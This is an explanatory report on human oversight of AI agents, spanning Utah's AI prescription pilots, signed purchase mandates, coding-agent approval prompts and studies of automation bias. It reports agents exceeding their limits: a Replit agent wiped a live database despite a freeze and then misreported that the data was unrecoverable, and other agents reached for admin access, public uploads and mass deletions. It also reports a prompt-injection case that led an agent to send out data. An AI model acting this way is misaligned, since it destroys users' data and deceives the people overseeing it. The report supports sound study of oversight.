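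Flecainide has since come off the list, and so has a headache medicine containing butalbital, a sedative. The state's slides also list better health-record requirements and clearer liability terms. According to the current FAQ, companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and they must either carry malpractice insurance covering the AI or insure themselves.

### The medical board and the College of Physicians

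The board that oversees Utah's physicians learned about the pilot only after patients could use it. In an April 20 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions with other drugs, and whether the medicine still works. Without one, it wrote, patients "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years".

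State officials refused the next day. Their reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), notes that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed, and objects that the board may make such recommendations only through public meetings. The officials also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the AI asks about everything on the board's list. They mainly argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was still approving every renewal.

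That answered the board's worry about the spring of 2026, but not about the later phases, in which nobody checks a renewal before the patient gets it. The board's argument also has a weakness. If every refill needs a fresh clinical decision, many ordinary refills fail that test too, including those a covering doctor approves in bulk. The pilot could therefore be no worse than usual care and still fail. Officials and the board have since formed a joint working group, and the state has asked for its help with about 40 new proposals.

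The American College of Physicians (2026), whose members include 163,000 internists, related subspecialists and medical students, urged the board in June to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair. The college wrote that concordance rates alone don't establish safety. It wanted studies to check whether the AI misses significant problems, wrongly approves or denies refills, or works less well for underserved patients. It also argued that physicians should stay involved, citing the cases in which they asked for more information.

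That last argument is only partly right. In most of those cases a second physician thought the information unnecessary, so many may reflect one doctor's caution rather than an error by the AI. But at the rates in the table, about 65 of every 1,000 requests would go straight to the pharmacy in the second phase even though the first physician to see them would have wanted to know more. The pilot was designed to find out whether that matters. Concordance can't show this, but it could be learned by comparing what later happened to those patients with what happened to similar patients who had ordinary refills.

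The college also pointed out that a refill request can be a chance to notice a patient getting worse. Doctronic's questions might reveal some of these declines, perhaps more than a hurried doctor would notice, because the software asks them every time. The state doesn't appear to have published a reply to the college, though the policies in its FAQ meet some of the college's demands. The newer pilots have outside auditors, and the state promises to verify companies' key figures, but the FAQ doesn't make independent clinical evidence a condition for moving to the second phase.

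Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-law scholar, warned in a commentary that TechTarget describes that once people have accepted an AI system, its developer may be able to change it substantially with much less scrutiny than it got at the start. Mello also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. The state has since listed Mello among its advisers on healthcare AI.

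### Legion Health's narrower pilot

Utah's second pilot is much narrower. In it, an AI from Legion Health, a psychiatric clinic, renews maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reported the agreement in April. The AI serves only stable patients on existing prescriptions, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*. It may not renew controlled drugs or antipsychotics, and it must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

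Legion's AI also has to meet a minimum rate of agreement with physicians. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of Legion's agreement, a physician reviews the first 250 requests before release and must agree with the AI on more than 98 percent of them. Physicians review the next 1,000 after release, and the threshold rises to more than 99 percent. Doctronic's signed agreement lists concordance among its benchmarks but sets no minimum. Doctronic's 91 percent would have failed Legion's first test, and so would the more generous figure of 97 percent.

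Legion can have at most four disagreements in the first 250 cases and nine in the next 1,000. An AI whose long-run agreement rate was only 97 percent would have about a one in eight chance of passing the first test by luck. A company could also raise its score by escalating every doubtful case, since the remaining ones would be easy to agree on. That might be safe, but more patients would wait for a clinician, and the state approved the pilot because up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care.

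A patient's stability is hard to verify from a conversation. The office's memorandum gives the example of a patient on a common type of antidepressant who has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which would be in the health record but not in the pharmacy data. Legion's AI asks how patients are doing, but someone at the start of a manic episode may feel very well and say so. As with Doctronic, a physician who reviews that conversation could agree with the AI and also miss the episode.

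### October 2026: prescriptions with no earlier prescription

In its April reply to the medical board, the state stressed that Doctronic's AI was "strictly prohibited" from initiating new prescriptions. Less than six months later, it approved another company's AI to initiate them. Nolla Health's app can prescribe acne treatments to adults in Utah who have never had them, from $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

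The state announced two other pilots with it. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise programmes for women. Neither had begun by October 8, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on to the state's experiment, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

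Nolla's AI looks at photographs of the patient's face and at answers to set questions, then chooses from treatments the programme has pre-approved. It can prescribe creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, but no pills. It must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

The state's FAQ and the ASCO article describe the human checks differently:

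| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology, on Nolla | State FAQ, on AI that starts treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves each prescription in advance, for 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve each prescription in advance |
| 2 | Daily review afterwards, for 500 patients | Weekly review afterwards, once agreement is at least 95 percent and the AI has missed no mandatory stop |
| 3 | Weekly review of a sample | Monthly review of at least 10 percent |

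Nolla's signed agreement governs wherever these accounts conflict. They agree that in the first stage, a human approves each action in place of the missing anchor, and that from the second stage on, no human confirms anything about the individual patient before the prescription goes out.

Humans still make other decisions, but none about the individual case. People approved the list of treatments and the eligibility rules, which amounts to a standing authorisation. A licensed physician is the prescriber of record for every prescription, and under the FAQ, a refill counts as physician-approved even if the approval comes only "through the protocol" that physicians set for the AI. Patients can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any hour. After a severe adverse event, the company must report to the state within 24 hours and return to full physician review.

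The FAQ's general answers don't fully reflect this. In one, the office writes that where an AI supports diagnosis, a licensed clinician reviews its work before it changes anyone's care, but under the FAQ's own description of the stages, that is true only of the first stage. Vaidya (2026) writes in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the three new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review.

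There is a reasonable case for starting with acne. It is visible, so a photograph may show much of what a doctor would learn from an examination. A wrong cream usually does little harm, and the patient can stop using it. H is therefore small in the cost model, and even a fairly high error rate may be acceptable if many people would otherwise go untreated. The office similarly demands more evidence when a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo.

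This also explains why the threshold is lower for starting treatment than for continuing it. Nolla's AI, which starts treatment, needs only 95 percent agreement from clinicians to advance, while Legion's, which continues treatment a clinician chose, needs more than 98 and then 99 percent. Nolla says clinicians have already agreed with more than 96 percent of its AI's recommendations, so it could pass its own test with a record that would fail Legion's. The state is relying on the drugs' low risk to compensate for both the lower threshold and the lack of an original prescription from a clinician. That reasoning would not apply to blood thinners or antidepressants.

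The exclusions also depend on patients answering accurately. A photograph can reveal severe acne, but the app probably has to take a patient's word that she isn't pregnant. The remote abortion services relied on patients' answers too, but they could send a patient for a scan if they were uncertain, and they asked patients to take a pregnancy test afterwards. A Nolla patient who becomes pregnant three months into treatment would have to know that this matters and report it.

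### The FDA has not stepped in

Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot leaves several federal questions open. One is whether the software is a medical device, which might need the FDA's permission before use on patients. Another is whether only licensed humans may prescribe these drugs.

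Utah says its agreements affect only the state's professional rules and leave the FDA's authority intact. Doctronic's agreement therefore requires the company to follow all federal law and get any federal permits it needs. That leaves the company with the legal risk if the FDA decides the software needs approval.

The agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's AI prescribing pilots, the Associated Press reported in July 2026, when the pilots covered only renewals. Another part of the federal health department, its research agency ARPA-H, is funding work in the same direction. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that ARPA-H has started a programme to build AI agents that manage heart disease, where a prescribing error can do far more harm than it would in treating acne.

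## How people approve the actions of software and shopping agents

In Utah, a patient asks for a prescription renewal, but a clinician made the original decision to prescribe. With most coding and shopping agents, the user both sets the task and confirms what the agent may do, whether or not they can read the code. These agents also take far more varied actions than renewing a prescription, so their makers have to decide which actions a person should see before the agent takes them.

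### One coding task under different kinds of approval

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a coding agent to add a gift-message box to the order page. The agent has to edit three files, run the tests several times, add a column to the database and publish the change. Halfway through, a test fails, and the agent tries to wipe the test database and rebuild it. But a settings file wrongly points to the live database, which holds the shop's orders.

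Under per-action approval, the agent asks its owner to approve each step. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The owner might approve ten edits and tests before the agent asks to reset the database. The owner could prevent the accident at that prompt, but the command looks the same whichever database the settings file names. After ten harmless prompts, the owner has little reason to open the file and check.

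Under plan approval, the agent first writes a plan and waits. The owner reads a few lines about the box, the column, the tests and the publication, and approves them once. This approval is an anchor that covers the plan and lasts for the task. The plan doesn't include wiping a database, but the shop is protected only if the software around the agent checks each command against the plan. Otherwise the agent can depart from it unnoticed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

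With a standing authorisation, the owner tells the software not to ask about some class of commands. A rule that covers only the tests would remove many of the prompts. The prompt for the reset would then be one of the few left, and the owner would be more likely to read it. A rule that allows any Python command would let the reset run without a prompt, because a Python program can do almost anything on the computer.

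Claude Code has since moved to a fourth arrangement, "auto mode", which became the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans on August 14, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An automated classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the ordinary prompts return. Like the owner, the classifier could miss the shop's reset if it isn't shown which database the settings file names. Anthropic has been giving it more of this kind of context. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved code, Anthropic now shows the classifier what the user hasn't saved.

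### Signed purchase mandates

A shopping agent may need to act while its user is asleep. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that lets a shop check whether a person authorised an agent's purchase. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes the example of a request to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100.

The agent first has to repeat back what it understands the user to want. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen that no language model controls, then displays the conditions, and the user confirms them with a fingerprint or similar check. This creates two signed digital documents:

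- **The checkout mandate** goes to the shop. It can limit which items the agent may buy, how many, and from which merchants.
- **The payment mandate** goes to the companies that handle the money. It can limit the amount, the payees, the cards or accounts, the dates, and the number and total cost of repeat purchases.

Both are "open" because no final order exists yet. They also contain a cryptographic key that ties them to this agent, so no other agent can use them.

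When the price falls, the shop sends the agent a signed description of the order. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that order with its own key and presents them along with the open ones. The shop checks the order against the user's conditions, and the payment companies check the amount. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary deterministic code for these checks, so a language model can't bypass them with persuasive text. If the shop isn't sure it can meet the request, it can require the user to return and approve the final order. AP2 also has a per-action approval mode, in which users who are present throughout see the finished order and sign it themselves.

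An open mandate is an anchor that specifies all five settings, whereas the Ryan Haight Act did not specify all of them. The user verifies a list of conditions that define the scope, an expiry time can set the lifetime, and the shop must refuse an order that has no valid mandate. In the documentation's example, the user authorises the purchase of one pair of gold sneakers from one shop for up to $200, and the authority lasts an hour.

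AP2 recommends giving a signed approval the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish the task. For the $100 shoes, that could be months, and by then the user may have bought another pair or lost their job. The price limit protects against paying too much but not against a change of mind. As with medical anchors, a shorter lifetime would reduce this risk, but the user would have to sign again more often.

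A computer also has to be able to check the limits. Another example in the documentation is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. The price is easy to check, but AP2 has no ready-made condition for "close to the main stage", so someone would have to list the acceptable seats or define a new kind of condition. Otherwise the shop may call the user back, and the concert could sell out before they answer. A patient who can't get an anchor in time faces a similar problem, although missing a prescription does much more harm than missing a concert.

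For repeat purchases, AP2 allows a mandate such as 12 monthly payments within a total budget. This is more like a standing authorisation, because the user doesn't see the later orders.

Mandates provide accountability better than an old prescription does, because the shopper has signed a statement that this agent may buy these shoes. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what the shopper and each company saw, but they can't prove that the shopper read the screen. AP2 leaves it to the payment networks to decide who bears the loss.

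The protocol's current version, 0.2, dates from April 2026, according to the vendor Eco. Guides to the first version, such as PayPal's, describe "cart" and "intent" mandates, which roughly correspond to closed and open checkout mandates. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure sign-in, and the alliance's working groups are continuing to standardise it.

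There appear to be no public figures on how many purchases use AP2, but shopping agents are spreading quickly. *Trust Me, I’m an Agent* (Birch, 2026) relays Meta's statements that 10 million people in the United States downloaded its Muse agent in 40 days, that shopping was the most common use, and that purchases averaged over $200. Those numbers don't show whether anyone signed a mandate. AP2 also has competitors, and PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, is developing its own way to tell banks and merchants what a consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

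### What users do with approval prompts

Nearly all the detailed public data on approvals come from Anthropic and concern its own products. The company benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions, so its interpretations of the data call for more caution than the counts it reports.

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, a habit it calls "approval fatigue." The approval rate alone can't establish this, because a perfect checker would approve 99 percent of commands if only one in a hundred were harmful. How often people approve harmful commands matters more, and paid testers in Anthropic's own controlled test stopped only about one in seven of them.

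Users treat plans very differently and reject 39 percent of them. This shows that they are willing to say no, but not that they are good at spotting danger in a plan, since a rejection may often mean only that the user prefers another approach. A plan arrives once, at a natural pause, and concerns something the user cares about, while the prompts can run to dozens or hundreds a day, each about a command the user may not understand.

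In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written standing authorisations, rules that let some commands run without a prompt. This share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5 percent of these rules allow any command, and another 43 percent allow a programming language such as Python, which permits nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts switched off.

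People also let agents act without approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people with around 750 sessions. This may reflect growing trust, but people who reach 750 sessions are also unusually committed users, and some may just have found the setting that skips manual approval.

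Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with about 5 percent for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

The reasons for the interruptions only partly support that view. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent). In 17 percent of cases they found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and in 7 percent they had enough help to continue alone. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons listed, although some corrections may have prevented harm. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more input. An interruption comes after the agent has started, so it can't stop a command that erases a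 database in a second.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Only 11 percent of its stops were to get approval or confirmation. The most common reason, at 35 percent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, which resembles asking them to approve a small plan partway through the work.

Anthropic studied nearly a million individual actions outside Claude Code, taken by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them, which Anthropic treats as an upper limit because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The share fell from 87 percent on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on complex ones. People seem to check less closely where mistakes are harder to foresee, perhaps because a complex task has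 too many steps to approve one by one.

Only 0.8 percent of these actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If agents asked only about those, a person would see one prompt for every 125 actions. However, an AI model classified each action, often without information about the surrounding system. Almost half of the actions were also in software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. An agent that sends payments or prescriptions would need to ask much more often.

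Anthropic has also compared harm under manual approval and auto mode. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. The model found serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 percent of the manual sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto-mode sessions.

This doesn't quite show that the classifier checks better than a person who reads the prompts, because users chose their own mode and flagged sessions are not typical. The manual sessions may also include commands that no one saw, since a user's broad rules allowing Python and similar programs still apply there, while auto mode ignores them. Overly broad standing authorisations could therefore explain part of the gap.

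### Destructive steps that nobody approved

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. Lemkin had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but he recovered them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

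Lemkin had made the kind of prior human decision that an anchor requires. But the freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and only the agent itself was enforcing it. An approved plan would have failed in the same way if nothing compared the agent's commands with it. A task approval would have worked as the anchor if its scope had excluded the live database and the agent had not been given the password. A prompt before the command might also have worked if it had made clear which database the command would erase, since Lemkin was alert to changes by then.

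Anthropic describes three cases from its own offices in which the auto-mode classifier stopped the agent in time. Each one went beyond what a person had decided, but they call for different limits:

| What the agent tried to do | Anchor that would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| Use a role with full administrative control, after a request for read-only access to billing | The request itself, if software limits the agent's access to what the user asked for |
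| Publish a report on a public code-sharing site, after an upload to an internal drive failed | Approval to share the report that names the permitted destination |
| Shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and delete hundreds of processors' worth of AI training jobs | An approved plan that lists the affected systems and caps their number |

In the first case, the user's request was narrow enough, but the agent exceeded it. The other two cases are harder because people rarely think to specify where a report must not go or how many programs a clean-up may affect. Default limits on public uploads and mass deletions would help even users who write careless plans.

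### Whether to ask people less often

Mitchell and her colleagues argue that agents make people worse at overseeing them. A user has to pursue their own goal while judging every step the agent takes. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them, so people fall back on quick judgements, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. Over time they also lose the skills they need to notice mistakes. Mitchell and her colleagues connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

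They still see value in human oversight, and they want developers to slow users down at strategic points and help them catch up on what the agent has been doing. They want employers to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue, and make sure they keep practising the underlying work. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from general use of AI, so it doesn't establish how quickly a programmer who supervises agents loses the ability to catch mistakes. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users suggests that at least some people stay engaged.

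The usual alternative to approving every action is to match approval to risk, as the Singapore Consensus does with its checkpoints for risky steps. Human oversight is only one of its ten principles for managing agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Others require no human attention when the agent acts, notably "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Least privilege would have protected Lemkin's database without anyone reading a prompt.

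In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) describe how such a system can sort actions. It first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. What goes on each list depends on whether someone can undo the action and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. In the shop example, editing the order page would be allowed, and erasing a live database would be forbidden or need approval.

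The same command can be harmless or disastrous. Sending code to a company's private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one may reveal trade secrets and can't be undone. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks whether the destination is public before the agent sends the code. A series of actions can also do damage that none of them would do alone. Huang and Zhou therefore recommend containment, such as isolated files, restricted network access and spending caps, to limit the damage when harmful actions get through.

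Anthropic argues from its data that a law requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that regulators should instead ask whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. The 97 percent approval rate and the testers' poor results support the claim about approvals. The case for monitoring is weaker, because nobody has shown that watching and interrupting catches the harmful actions that approval prompts miss. Auto mode also moves much of the checking from people to another AI system. Bengio and colleagues warn that when developers use AI to oversee AI, human operators may struggle to verify that oversight.

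Fewer prompts could also worsen the problem Mitchell and colleagues describe. Someone who sees one action in 125 may give it full attention but know too little about the other 124 to judge it. Approving a plan at the start gives the person some of that knowledge, and the 39 percent rejection rate suggests people take this kind of question seriously. The agent could then ask again only when it needs to depart from the plan, and show what has changed since the approval. In software, the person can often also test the result. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work may take much more effort in medicine, law and finance, so the habits of experienced programmers may not carry over to a doctor who supervises prescriptions.

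## Experiments on how well people check an AI's proposals

Researchers test people with a set of AI proposals, some of them deliberately wrong, because approval records from real use don't show how many harmful actions people failed to stop. The detection rate is the share of the wrong proposals that people stop. Whether a confirmation rule is worth the burden it imposes depends largely on this rate.

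These experiments matter more for anchors in which a person confirms something an AI has drafted, such as a coding agent's plan or a renewal in the first phase of Utah's pilot, because automation bias can affect that decision. The doctor who first prescribed lisinopril chose it before any AI was involved, so no AI proposal could have swayed that choice.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three cases. Physicians with the unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those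 with the flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

That average includes three cases in which both groups got the same advice. If the errors lowered performance only on the cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. Some of that gap reflects the loss of good advice, which the comparison group had on those cases, rather than harm from bad advice. No group worked without AI, so the two effects can't be separated.

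All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The course clearly didn't fully protect them from being misled by the AI, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. Using the AI was optional, and about 70 percent of the physicians consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

Experience seems to help more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate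 fell from 82 to 46 percent.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial on lung tissue in which specialists did much better. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and only 12 of those 120 met a strict definition of harm from adopting its error. But because the AI was right nearly 98 percent of the time, even careless checking would have done limited damage.

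### People who approved an agent's actions

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested approval prompts on 80 volunteers. Each judged 12 proposed actions, six of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A malicious note from a supplier leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send the auditor that file. The user has approved the auditor and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

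Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions stopped | Sound actions refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

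With the short description, people let through more than half of the unsafe actions. With better prompts, they caught more but also refused more sound requests. Half of the actions in the study were unsafe, and in real use the share would be far smaller. If it were one in 100, replacing the short description with the consequence display would stop about 31 more unsafe actions and block about 580 more sound ones over 10,000 requests. That would be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for calendar entries. The estimate also depends on people staying as alert when nearly every request is harmless, which seems unlikely.

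In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach. Not every approval of overreach was a mistake, since 30 of them let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But 12 of the 34 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, which the day's tasks did not require.

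Checking finished work was harder. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and a series of programming tasks. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the automatic checks. The participants knew these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks that had one, or 39 percent.

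Paid testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only about one in seven harmful commands. Detection rates vary greatly with the task, the reviewer and the display, so a regulator can't assume that a rate measured in one setting holds in another.

### Time, skill and repetition

Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Looking longer probably helped, but repairing a defect also takes time, so the difference in times overstates the benefit. Beginning programmers fixed 17 percent of the defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no apparent difference.

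People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An employer will therefore learn very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

People fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in their first three tasks and 51 percent in the next three. They saw the results of their earlier work between the two sets, so either the feedback or the practice could explain the improvement.

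A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had openly failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when there was one trouble-free task in between. The numbers are small and some tasks were much harder than others, though the difference remained after adjusting for difficulty.

Sessions lasted about 20 minutes in Hossain's study and about 11 in Yan's, and none of these experiments had people supervise an agent for months. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. If that is typical, short experiments overstate how well people check over the long term.

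### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

One possible remedy is to have reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each, then saw the AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But when a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in only 31 of 48 cases (65 percent).

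Physicians who thought that at least one source cited by the AI supported its wrong answer kept their own right answer in 8 of 23 cases, while those who saw no such support kept theirs in 23 of 25. Citations are supposed to make an answer easier to check, but here physicians who thought the citations supported the AI gave up correct answers more often. The citations may not explain the whole gap, because the questions with convincing citations may also have been harder.

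Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw the AI first, so their study can't show whether answering first helped. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested both orders in a randomised trial. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians in that trial did better with the AI than with conventional resources in either order, but clinicians and the AI together didn't clearly beat the AI alone. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) gives some support for judging first. Its physicians rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis, but they were more susceptible to the AI's errors when its output came early and with little help in interpreting it.

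Forming a judgment before seeing the AI's proposal also takes time. A doctor can do this for one patient's case, but nobody will work out each of a coding agent's 200 commands before reading it.

### Showing consequences

Many approval prompts give people too little information to judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that they show a command, such as "python3 setup.py", but not what it will do to the user's files.

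The table above suggests that better information helps a good deal, but it is less clear that how the information is arranged matters. After adjustment, people shown the consequence display approved about 8 percentage points fewer unsafe actions than people shown a log of the same facts, but the 95 percent interval runs from 20 points fewer to 4 points more. When a violation depended on several linked steps, each group missed 7 of 30.

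A clearer display can also make people more confident in their mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built a display that listed a task's requirements, the agent's assumptions and the evidence for each. Twelve employees of a large technology company used it to judge whether an agent's answers were right. They found errors faster than with the ordinary display, but their overall accuracy barely changed (77 percent, compared with 73). When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6 with the ordinary display.

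The two designs get their information from different sources, which may be important. The display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested repeated the agent's own account, so it put a green check mark beside any requirement the agent wrongly reported as met. The design by Hossain and colleagues uses a separate monitor that records what the agent did. However, the volunteers saw only correct statements of consequences, and a real monitor will make mistakes. In a separate test, their monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations.

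The monitor could also block actions without human confirmation. In 120 attacks on one agent, this cut the unsafe actions carried out from 52 to 6. The agent finished 100 of 120 ordinary tasks, down from 104. If monitors work that well outside the laboratory, human reviewers would be most useful for the cases monitors can't resolve.

### Asking less often, or at better moments

In Yan's experiment, people who received fewer prompts spent longer on each one but blocked no more of the overreach. For one group, an AI let eight of the 18 actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. These people spent about 12 seconds on each prompt and blocked 53.9 percent of the overreach, compared with 8 seconds and 59.6 percent for people who had to approve every action.

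Letting people set their own rules worked even less well. Participants in another group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked about 40 percent of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an action that went too far, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Yan can't say why, but perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

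The "never" rules stopped 31 cases of overreach without a prompt, but they also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. A prior decision can spare people a later check only if it settles whether the agent may act, and most of these participants didn't want to settle that in advance.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated when an agent should pause for confirmation, given how often it errs and how long people take to check and repair its work. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.5 percent less time on this schedule than with a single check at the end, and each check was 38 percent quicker because there was less to review. If the agent's mistake came late in the task, the extra checks took slightly more time than they saved. The study measured speed, not how many errors people missed. The agent could also redo any faulty step, whereas a payment or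 a deletion has to be checked before it happens.

### Testing the reviewers

Employers could measure how often their own staff catch an agent's wrong proposals. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, suggest that banks periodically add wrong but harmless proposals to a reviewer's queue and intercept any that the reviewer approves. They also want banks to track how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. If the records show that reviewers approve proposals reflexively, the bank would have to classify the agent as one that works alone and asks for help only when it is unsure, whatever its settings.

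Hsu and colleagues don't report a trial of this proposal. The brief improvement after a visible failure in the programming study suggests that planted errors might sharpen attention but would have to come often. Even if they don't change how people behave, the bank would learn from them how well its human check works.

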